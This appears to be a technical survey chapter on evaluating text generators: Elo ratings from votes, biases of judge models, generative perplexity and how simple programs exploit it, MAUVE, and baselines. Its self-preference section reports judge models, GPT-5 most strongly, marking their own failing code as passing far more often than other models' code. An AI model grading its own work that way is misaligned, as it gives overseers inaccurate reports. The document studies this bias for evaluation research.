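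### From votes to ratings

With many systems, a table of pairwise wins is hard to read, so researchers convert it into one number per system. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each system i a strength βᵢ, such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, as *JudgeArena* (2026) does, puts them on the Elo scale known from chess. In terms of the ratings R, the formula becomes

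$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A system 100 points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of its comparisons. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or 70 points. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 to every rating would leave them all unchanged.

The original Elo method updates both players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once. The public voting site Chatbot Arena does the same.

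Both methods assume that a single number can describe each system's quality. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, they predict that X beats Z 69% of the time. But if raters prefer X for code and Z for poems, how often X beats Z will depend on the mix of questions. Both methods also treat every vote as a judgment of quality. If a judge's preference for long answers raises the wordier system's win rate from 50% to 60%, that system gains 70 points.

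### What sways a judge model

**Position.** Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two answers to judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early Claude in 24%. The test was hard because the answers were sometimes too similar even for people to tell apart. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from different model families, using older Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models as judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random choice would change it in only 50%, so these judges were partly following the order itself.

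*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that position bias is now negligible in five judge models, most of them newer, but the two answers in its test were identical. Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that judges call a tie on identical answers, so the test can't show that position bias has shrunk, though it may have.

**Length and formatting.** Soumik's other tests are more informative. In one, 50 answers competed against versions of themselves that were almost three times as long but added no facts. In another, the same content appeared as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or more formatted answer, minus the share for the other one:

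| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting may make an answer easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, although two people are a very small sample and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway human raters too.

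A judge model that often prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or the family may write better answers. Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen's answers were better. The average bias across the four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking of chat models.

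Familiarity seems to explain part of this. The judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families. When the researchers accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the family effect shrank by 61%.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies overstated self-preference. A judge model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by accident. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for that. When they repeated four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. The correction reduced the rate of undeserved votes for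 itself from 37.6% to 4.9% for one Qwen model, and from 43.5% to 22.9% for a Gemma model, which is still high.

Judge models also favor their own output when the judgment is not a matter of taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. This was by far the highest ratio; Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. GPT-5's ratio was smaller among problems of similar difficulty, but still between 7 and 15 in three groups out of four. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, relative to a vote of five other models.

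### How much do the remedies help?

Soumik tested several remedies on 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, with ties as a possible answer:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapped | Rubric | Reasoning first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
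| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

To cancel out position bias, the judge can be asked twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a tie declared if the verdicts conflict. This helped a little here, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Accuracy fell because many correct verdicts became ties.

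The rubric, which asked for scores on five criteria before the verdict, changed little by itself. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude most, by 7 points on these pairs and 13 on LLMBar, and also weakened some judges' preference for formatting. Only three of the twenty gains in the table remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons: those from combining all three remedies, for Claude and for Flash, and the one from reasoning for Claude.

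None of the remedies reduced length bias in every judge. Researchers can instead correct for length by estimating the result for equally long texts. In Narayanan's analysis of SummEval, this made little difference. The system that wrote a summary explained 39.5% of the variance in the judge's scores before the correction and 36.9% after it. The correction may matter more for chatbot answers, which vary much more in length than news summaries. It can also remove real differences in quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete.

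Pombal and colleagues tested a different kind of rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about a single answer. Judges favoured their own answers less with such a list than in pairwise comparisons. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced this bias further but did not remove it.

Combining judges' votes helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 84 cases in which a specialised rating model was confident and wrong. The median of three general language models repeated the wrong rating in 73 of them. These were the most confident errors, so the overlap is lower for errors in general, but still well above what independent mistakes would produce. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that swapping presentation order and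 adding judges reduces the differences between judges but leaves the biases they share. For instance, the judge models' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

### Agreement on average

In many studies, judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people agreed on which answers were correct with a kappa of 0.80 (like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Individual judges agreed with those people at 0.79 to 0.81. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six raters agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule, which was close to the rate of agreement among the raters themselves.

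In *Frankentext* (2025), human raters and a judge model compared stories on fairly narrow questions, such as plot and development. The human raters agreed with each other more than with the judge on every quality. The judge's correlation with them was 0.41 for plot and only 0.22 for development.

Some of the favourable results also depend on an uneven comparison. Researchers often measure a judge model's agreement with the median of several people's ratings, and compare this with the agreement between individual people. A median is easier to agree with because individual quirks cancel out. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others. On three datasets of ratings for code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code, the best judges from the original studies then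 fell below the human level. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

A judge model's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan's largest judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the SummEval experts but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers on the same summaries.

But even a high and fair agreement figure doesn't show which system is better, because the direction of the errors matters too. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of summaries by our hypothetical systems Alder and Birch, and prefer each system 500 times. A judge agrees with them on 850 pairs, or 85%. If its 150 errors are evenly divided, it also reports a draw. But if the judge favours bullet points and Birch uses more of them, all 150 errors could go in Birch's favour. Birch would then win 650 to 350, a lead of 108 Elo points, with the same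 agreement figure. Over many comparisons, errors in both directions mostly cancel out, but a bias towards one system remains. *CulturalRiddles* gives a reason to take this seriously, since its judges matched human agreement and still shared about two-thirds of their errors.

### A model that repeats itself

When people or judge models rate texts one at a time, they can't tell whether a model repeats itself. Suppose a model writes five stories for the same prompt, and careful readers give them 4.6, 4.2, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, for an average of 4.1. A second model writes only the first story, every time, and scores 4.6. An average can't exceed its highest value, so no strategy scores higher than repeating the best text. Pairwise comparison has the same problem, because the repeated story would also win most of its comparisons.

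Developers can move towards this extreme by changing the decoding settings. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of decoding method as a trade-off between quality and variety. A system may therefore score higher on quality only because it gave up more variety than its rival. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proposes detecting this by combining human ratings of each text with the probability that the model assigns to it. A model that keeps producing the same few texts gives them unusually high probabilities, which distinguishes them from human writing even if each one reads well. Almost all the stories from Vicentino's autoregressive model began with the same word, which a reader who saw only one story could not have noticed.

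## How can models be compared on open-ended text that has no right answer?

When a model writes a story or a piece of web text, there is no correct answer to compare it with, and readers who see one text at a time can't tell whether the model keeps writing the same thing. Researchers who develop new architectures therefore often rely on probabilities. They can measure how well the new model predicts human text, or use another model to measure how predictable the new model's own text is. Both methods can mislead, and the second can give a very good score to nonsense.

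### Bits per byte

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, but bits per byte does not. It adds up the model's surprisal over the whole text, using base-2 logarithms, and divides by the number of bytes the text takes up on a computer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

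The two models in the earlier example had perplexities of 4 and 2, although both gave the text a probability of 1/64. That probability corresponds to 6 bits, so if the text has 12 bytes, both models score 0.5 bits per byte.

The models still have to predict the same text for their scores to be comparable. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) found that GPT-2 Large's perplexity on human writing was 17.1 for web pages from OpenWebText and 56.9 for news from LM1B. The LM1B passages were much shorter, which left the model less context for prediction. LM1B's sentences are also shuffled, as Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers*, so one sentence is little help in predicting the next. Comparisons between languages are difficult too, because an English letter usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three.

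### Why diffusion models report a bound

An autoregressive model writes a text in only one order, so the text's probability is a simple product. A masked diffusion model can arrive at the same text in many ways, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them. Ten tokens filled in one at a time have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text. Some diffusion models work with continuous numbers instead of tokens and convert them to text at the end. Their exact probability requires adding up the probability of every set of numbers that converts to the same text, which is also generally impractical to compute.

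The upper bound that researchers compute instead is enough for some comparisons. If a diffusion model's bound is 20 and an autoregressive model's exact perplexity is 22 on the same text and tokens, the diffusion model predicts better, because its true perplexity is at most 20. If the bound is 24, either model could be better.

Two diffusion models are harder to compare, because the gap between the bound and the true perplexity depends on the model's design. If one model has a bound of 24 and a true perplexity of 23, while another has a bound of 26 and a true perplexity of 20, the bounds rank them in the wrong order. Nobody can detect the error, because the true perplexities are unknown. Pynadath and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable for this reason.

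Perplexity is usually calculated without the decoding settings, and including them can make it useless. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens gives zero probability to any human text containing one of them, so the perplexity becomes infinite.

### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity needs only samples of a model's writing. A researcher has the model write N texts of n tokens each, and a second, frozen model (the scorer) computes how predictable they are:

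$$\text{generative perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p_{\text{scorer}}\left(x^{(i)}_j \mid x^{(i)}_{<j}\right)\right)$$

The scorer is usually GPT-2 Large, and lower values count as better. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), which presents a new diffusion method, uses the measure because likelihoods don't directly test sample quality, and because people tend to find text fluent when the scorer assigns it high probability.

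The formula looks much like ordinary perplexity, but the two texts have swapped roles. Ordinary perplexity takes human text and asks how probable the tested model finds it. Generative perplexity takes the tested model's text and asks how probable the scorer finds it. If G is the distribution of the generated texts and R is the scorer's distribution, the average surprisal of a text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log R(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log G(x)]}_{\text{entropy of } G} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\log\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}\right]}_{\text{divergence of } G \text{ from } R}$$

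The entropy is high when the generator's texts vary a lot. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the generator produces every text as often as the scorer would, and positive otherwise. A generator can therefore lower its score by resembling the scorer more closely or by producing less varied text. Ordinary perplexity also splits into an entropy and a divergence, but its entropy term is the entropy of the human text, which is the same for every model.

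Take a scorer that knows only three one-token texts, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Human writers use them in the same proportions. The table compares three generators, with entropy and divergence in bits:

| Shares of A, B and C | Entropy | Divergence | Generative perplexity | Ordinary perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.50 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
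| 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.06 | 0.19 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite |

The generator that matches the human proportions exactly gets the worst generative perplexity, and the one that repeats A forever gets the best. Franca and Tong prove that, in general, no generator can score better than one that endlessly repeats the scorer's most probable text, and that any move toward that generator improves the score.

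Repetition within a text also improves its score by lowering its perplexity. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. The average perplexity under GPT-2 Large fell from 412 to 4.84. A few very high values inflate the average of 412, but perplexity didn't rise for any passage. In another test, they removed only the last punctuation mark of each passage, and the average rose from 169 to 280.

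### Nonsense with a good score

Researchers often report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity to catch repetitive text. They compute it for each text from the relative frequencies of its tokens. A text that repeats a single token has an entropy of 0, and a text that uses 400 different tokens equally often has an entropy of ln 400, or 5.99. Human texts from OpenWebText average about 5.5.

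Franca and Tong tested this safeguard with four simple programs that involve no training. The programs use only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- Top-64 draws each token at random from the 64 most common ones.
- Mirror-5000 draws half a text from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it to make the second half.
- Phrase bank-5000 strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most frequent ones.
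- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when the list ends. It writes the same text every time.

Periodic-400's text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". Each source in the table supplied 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens:

| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers (OpenWebText) | 17.1 | 5.48 |
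| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| MDLM (masked diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic-400 has a better generative perplexity than every trained model except CoBit-M, and the highest entropy in the table. GPT-2 probably assigns very low probability to the first 400 tokens and high probability to the rest, which repeat a list already in its context. Shorter lists get even better perplexities. Versions with entropy within the range of the trained models scored between 4.73 and 7.14, well below human text.

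The other programs are less convincing as attacks. Top-64 and Phrase bank-5000 could be detected because their unigram entropy is clearly lower than that of the trained models. But Mirror-5000's entropy is within the trained models' range, and one program that passes is enough to show that the two numbers together don't guarantee sensible text.

Unigram entropy fails to detect the problem with Periodic-400 because it is calculated separately for each text and ignores word order. Franca and Tong suggest also measuring how much the token at a given position varies from one text to the next. For Periodic-400 this position-wise entropy is 0. Dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy removes the reward for writing the same text every time, but Mirror-5000 then scores better than every trained diffusion model in the test. This is because its tokens vary between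 texts at every position, and the measure doesn't detect that the second half of each text is a copy of the first.

Correcting for this by subtracting an estimate of the generator's full entropy would take far too many samples. If 1,024 sampled texts are all different, a simple estimate is the same whether the model could have written two thousand texts or two billion.

### Text GANs

The same problem arose in the late 2010s with generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one network, the discriminator, to distinguish generated text from human text, and another, the generator, to write text that the discriminator mistakes for human text. Developers hoped this would fix a weakness of ordinary language models, which are trained on human text but have to continue their own, possibly flawed, text when they write.

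The developers of an early text GAN, SeqGAN, tested it on artificial data from a small network with known probabilities. They had this network score the generated texts, which amounts to generative perplexity with a perfect scorer. Several later GAN papers used the same test. Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2020), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, then tried an ordinary language model at different temperatures. The table shows the average surprisal of the generated text, where lower is better:

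| Model | Average surprisal |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At its normal temperature, the language model has the worst score in the table. Lowering the temperature puts it far ahead of every GAN, with no further training. The best score comes from a temperature of 0.001, where the model is useless because it writes practically the same text every time. GAN training probably improved scores in a similar way, at least in part. Caccia and colleagues saw the variety of a generator's text drop sharply as soon as GAN training began.

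For a fairer comparison, Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. This gives a curve for each model, so researchers can compare the quality of two models at the same level of diversity. The ordinary language model did better than the GANs along the whole curve, although the team had tried 300 combinations of settings for their own GAN and a sixth as many for the language model. One related method, CoT, matched the language model on the artificial data but did worse on news text.

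Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each model, then retrained each one seven times with its best settings. No GAN was convincingly better than the ordinary language model, but a simple version of SeqGAN came close. Human raters gave its sentences 3.49 out of 5 on average, against 3.37 for the language model, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

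The raters judged sentences one at a time, so they could not detect a lack of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues therefore also trained a new language model on each system's output and measured its perplexity on human sentences, because a system that writes only a few kinds of sentence provides poor training material. The perplexity was 80.3 after training on the language model's sentences and a worse 94.6 after training on SeqGAN's. SeqGAN's sentences were apparently less varied than the language model's and at most slightly better in quality.

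### A rounding error that lowered the temperature

Temperature distorted the comparison between masked diffusion models and autoregressive models, even though no one had changed it. Researchers had found that masked diffusion models reached lower generative perplexity when they generated text in more steps, and some results looked better than those of autoregressive models. But with as many as 50,000 steps, the text was full of repeated phrases such as "I bet!" and "I said".

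*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traces the problem to the way the program drew random tokens. For each candidate token, it picked a random number u between 0 and 1 and added −ln(−ln u) to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then chose the token with the highest total. With exact arithmetic, this method chooses each token with the correct probability.

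An unlikely token needs a very large bonus to win, so u has to be extremely close to 1. Numbers stored with 32 bits can't get close enough, which limits the bonus. Unlikely tokens then win too rarely, much as they would at a lower temperature. More steps make this worse, because the chance of filling any particular blank at a given step becomes tiny and the draw depends more on rare, large bonuses.

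NVIDIA's page on the research gives the results of changing only this part of the program:

| Random draw | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit numbers | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit numbers, with the bonus limited as in 32-bit | 28.64 | 5.12 |

The third row shows that the limit on the bonus caused the effect. The same trained model's generative perplexity was four times worse once the program drew tokens correctly. At a temperature low enough to match the entropy of the masked diffusion models, autoregressive models did far better. Earlier papers had in effect compared a diffusion model at a reduced temperature with an autoregressive model at full temperature.

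Franca and Tong recommend that papers state the numerical precision used. In their tests, the masked diffusion model MDLM scored 110.5 with an entropy of 5.64, close to the 64-bit result.

### Can curves save generative perplexity?

Pynadath and colleagues want to keep generative perplexity but compare whole curves, as Caccia and colleagues did with GANs. They start from the same sum of entropy and divergence. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy per token falls by δ, generative perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.3 in entropy, which would look harmless in a table, lowers perplexity by 26%.

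Choosing slightly different temperatures for each of three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, can completely change their ranking, even when all the entropies look reasonable. A developer who wanted a particular model to win could probably find settings that produce that result.

They propose running each model at a range of temperatures, plotting generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and comparing the curves at equal entropy or equal perplexity. They suggest concentrating on entropies between 5.37 and 5.55, which cover the middle half of OpenWebText texts. Duo did best at the typical entropy of human text, while CANDI did best at the typical perplexity of human text.

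The method rests on three assumptions, which Pynadath and colleagues state openly:

1. The scorer is a good substitute for the distribution of human text.
2. Generative perplexity ranks models correctly by the average surprisal of their text under the scorer.
3. Unigram entropy ranks models correctly by the full entropy of their text.

The second is fairly safe with enough samples. The first is more doubtful because GPT-2 Large is an old and fairly weak model, although it was trained on a very similar collection of web pages.

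The third is the weakest. Pynadath and colleagues defend it by arguing that unigram entropy roughly equals the average entropy at each position, and that this average sets a ceiling on the full entropy per token. But a model with a lower ceiling can still have a higher full entropy. Periodic-400, an extreme case, has a unigram entropy of 5.93 and a full entropy of 0.

The rounding error is a less artificial example. Correcting it raised unigram entropy by 0.49, which should multiply perplexity by about 1.6 if the divergence stays the same, but perplexity rose by a factor of 4. Either the divergence also grew, or unigram entropy missed much of the change in variety, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.

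Some recent papers already report both generative perplexity and entropy at several settings. In *Unifusion*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) convert GPT-2 into a diffusion model and test it with 16 to 256 steps, using five random seeds. At 256 steps, the smaller version has a generative perplexity of 97.8 and an entropy of 5.26, and the larger one has 71.5 and 5.67. They report that no model of the same size beats theirs on both measures.

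This claim is more informative than a single perplexity, but it is modest, because a rival with much better perplexity and slightly lower entropy would not count as better. One rival reached a perplexity of 60.0 with an entropy of 5.01, and Jiang and colleagues show a garbled, repetitive sample from it to explain why they don't consider it superior. Periodic-400 would beat both of their models on both measures if the test conditions were the same.

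### MAUVE

A researcher can compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones instead of scoring each text separately. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known measure of this kind. It covers two types of error: writing things that people wouldn't, and failing to write things that people would.

If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the distribution of generated text, the divergence of Q from P captures the first error, and the divergence of P from Q captures the second. But the second is infinite if there is any human text that the model can't produce. MAUVE therefore compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Varying λ between 0 and 1 gives a curve of points

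$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)}\right)$$

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common.

Nobody can compute these divergences over all possible texts, so a program simplifies the problem:

1. It collects a few thousand human texts and as many generated ones.
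2. A language model, usually GPT-2 Large, converts each text into an embedding.
3. The program sorts all the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, so that similar texts end up together.
4. It counts the share of human texts and of generated texts in each cluster, and computes the curve from these shares.

Suppose there are only two clusters, sport and politics. The human texts are split equally between them, but the model writes only about sport. With λ = 1/2, the mixture is 75% sport and 25% politics. The divergence from the mixture is 0.29 for the generated texts and 0.14 for the human ones, so this point on the curve is at (0.24, 0.49). A model that covered both topics equally would be at (1, 1). The sport-only model would score low even if all its articles were excellent.

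Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on web text that GPT-2 generated. Always choosing the most probable token, which makes GPT-2 repeat itself, scored 0.02. Plain sampling scored 0.88, and sampling without the least likely tokens scored 0.94. Human raters also preferred the last method to plain sampling.

They also tested a natural fix for generative perplexity, which is to reward a model for matching the perplexity of human text instead of minimizing perplexity. Their program picks the first 15% of a text's tokens at random, then chooses each later token to bring the running perplexity close to the human value. The resulting text is nonsense and has a MAUVE score of 0.06, yet its perplexity differs from the human value by only 0.05.

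Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.81 for the gap in perplexity. However, the raters were crowd workers. All eight systems were also versions of GPT-2, so the result provides little evidence of how well MAUVE compares different architectures.

MAUVE scores also depend on choices that papers don't always report. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the number grew. The embedding model matters even more. Changing it moved the diffusion model ELF-M from second place to ninth. With the embedding model fixed, four formulas for the distance between collections gave nearly the same rankings.

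### Measuring the difference by compression

To avoid embeddings, Franca and Tong propose Jeffreys coding divergence, a measure based on compression. They fit one compression program to human text and another to generated text. Each program learns which characters tend to follow which, and uses fewer bits to store text that follows the same patterns. Franca and Tong then use both programs to compress new texts from both sources.

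If the human-text program uses 2.0 bits per byte for new human text and the generated-text program uses 2.3, the 0.3 difference measures how much of human writing the model fails to cover. The same comparison on new generated text measures how much the model writes that people wouldn't. The score is the average of the two differences, and lower is better.

The separate differences can be more useful than their average. Plaid's differences are 0.085 for coverage and 0.075 for unfamiliar text, so its errors are balanced. ELF-M's are 0.181 and 0.050, which suggests that its texts look realistic but lack variety. Periodic-400 has a coverage difference of 5.94, while no trained model exceeds 0.48.

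The measure is severely limited because the programs use at most the previous two and a half bytes as context. They can learn common spellings and short words, but a story that contradicts itself in every paragraph could still get an excellent score. Franca and Tong recommend combining the measure with others that cover more of the text.

### What happens when the measures disagree?

Franca and Tong compared 12 trained models on OpenWebText with six measures of the distance from human text, including MAUVE and the compression measure. They also collected pairwise votes from people and from four judge models, and converted them into Elo ratings. The table shows some of the results. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score between pairs of texts from the same source, so a high value means that the texts resemble each other. The average rank covers all six distance measures and includes the four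 untrained programs, so it runs from 1 to 16:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Average rank | Elo, Nemotron judge | Elo, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 17.1 | 0.050 | 1.000 | – | 2553 | 1555 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 | 0.047 | 0.925 | 2.58 | 1681 | 1511 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 0.051 | 0.896 | 4.00 | 2026 | 1594 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 0.044 | 0.827 | 5.08 | 1505 | 1406 |
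| ELF-M | 22.0 | 0.077 | 0.862 | 5.67 | 1817 | 1628 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 0.545 | 0.307 | 12.00 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 15.08 | 679 | – |

CoBit-M has the best generative perplexity of the trained models but the worst average rank, because its texts are far more alike than human texts, as measured by Self-BLEU. When it used more steps, its generative perplexity improved but its distance from human text grew.

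This is also a problem for the curve method. CoBit-M beats Plaid on both generative perplexity (19.3 to 20.7) and unigram entropy (5.39 to 5.32), so under the three assumptions of Pynadath and colleagues, it must be closer to the scorer's distribution. But most of the evidence favors Plaid, including votes by people and by the Nemotron judge. Unigram entropy most likely ranks the two systems in the wrong order, and this time both are real models that researchers built in good faith.

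The autoregressive baseline has the best average rank, although three diffusion models beat it on generative perplexity. A paper that reported only generative perplexity could present any of the three as an advance over autoregressive models. (Plaid has 1.3 billion parameters, and models have to match in size and training before such a result says anything about architecture.)

The ratings also have limits. Three of the four judge models rated all the untrained programs below all the trained models, as they should. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts as bad, and its ratings were close to useless. Nemotron picked a winner more often, but it compared only two texts at a time, and it ranked the repetitive CoBit-M slightly above the autoregressive baseline.

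In the human study, nine people made 300 usable comparisons, between 41 and 49 for each source, and saw only the first 35 words of each text. With so few votes, a rating can easily be off by 50 points, which may be why ELF-M and Plaid were rated above human writers. Thirty-five words are also too few to show whether a text stays coherent. Nemotron, which was given the full texts, rated human writers more than 500 points above any model. Across the 12 trained models, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with those from the human study.

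Among the trained models, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and Nemotron's ratings was 0.90. Generative perplexity seems to be a decent measure of fluency when nobody is trying to exploit it, but it doesn't reliably measure variety.

Franca and Tong therefore recommend a set of measures: ratings from a judge model checked against people, unigram and position-wise entropy, and several distances from human text that rely on different representations. They also propose testing any new measure by checking whether it ranks their four untrained programs last.

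The drawback of using several measures is that often no model is best on all of them. On OpenWebText, four models each scored best on at least one of the six distance measures. Averaging the models' ranks arbitrarily gives each measure equal weight. Someone who needs a single readable article might reasonably choose Plaid, while someone who needs thousands of varied texts might choose the autoregressive baseline.

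## Which baselines should a new text-generation system face?

Whichever measure researchers use, they also have to decide which other systems to run it on. Five kinds of baseline are common, and each helps to answer a different question:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| A trivial rule, such as copying the start of the article | Does the test require any skill? |
| A standard pretrained model, fine-tuned for the task | Is the new system better than one that anybody can download? |
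| The best available system | Is there a reason to use the new one? |
| The new system without its new part | Did the new part cause the improvement? |
| A human writer | How much room is left for improvement? |

Few papers include all five, and most do not need to. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences in computational linguistics, tells reviewers that a paper only needs enough evidence to support its own claim. The right baselines therefore depend on what the developers want to claim.

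### Trivial rules

News articles usually open with the most important facts, so copying the first three sentences makes a decent summary. Researchers call this rule Lead-3. Lewis and colleagues, who developed BART, list its ROUGE-1 scores next to those of neural systems:

| System | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the opening | 40.42 | 16.30 |
| Pointer-generator network (2017) | 36.44 | 29.70 |
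| Pointer-generator network with coverage (2017) | 39.53 | 28.10 |
| Best other system listed | 43.33 | 38.81 |
| BART (2019) | 44.16 | 45.14 |

The pointer-generator network was a well-known summariser that could copy words from the article as well as write new ones. An added mechanism called coverage tracked what the summary had already dealt with, to stop it from repeating itself. Even with coverage, the network scored about a point lower than Lead-3 on CNN/DailyMail.

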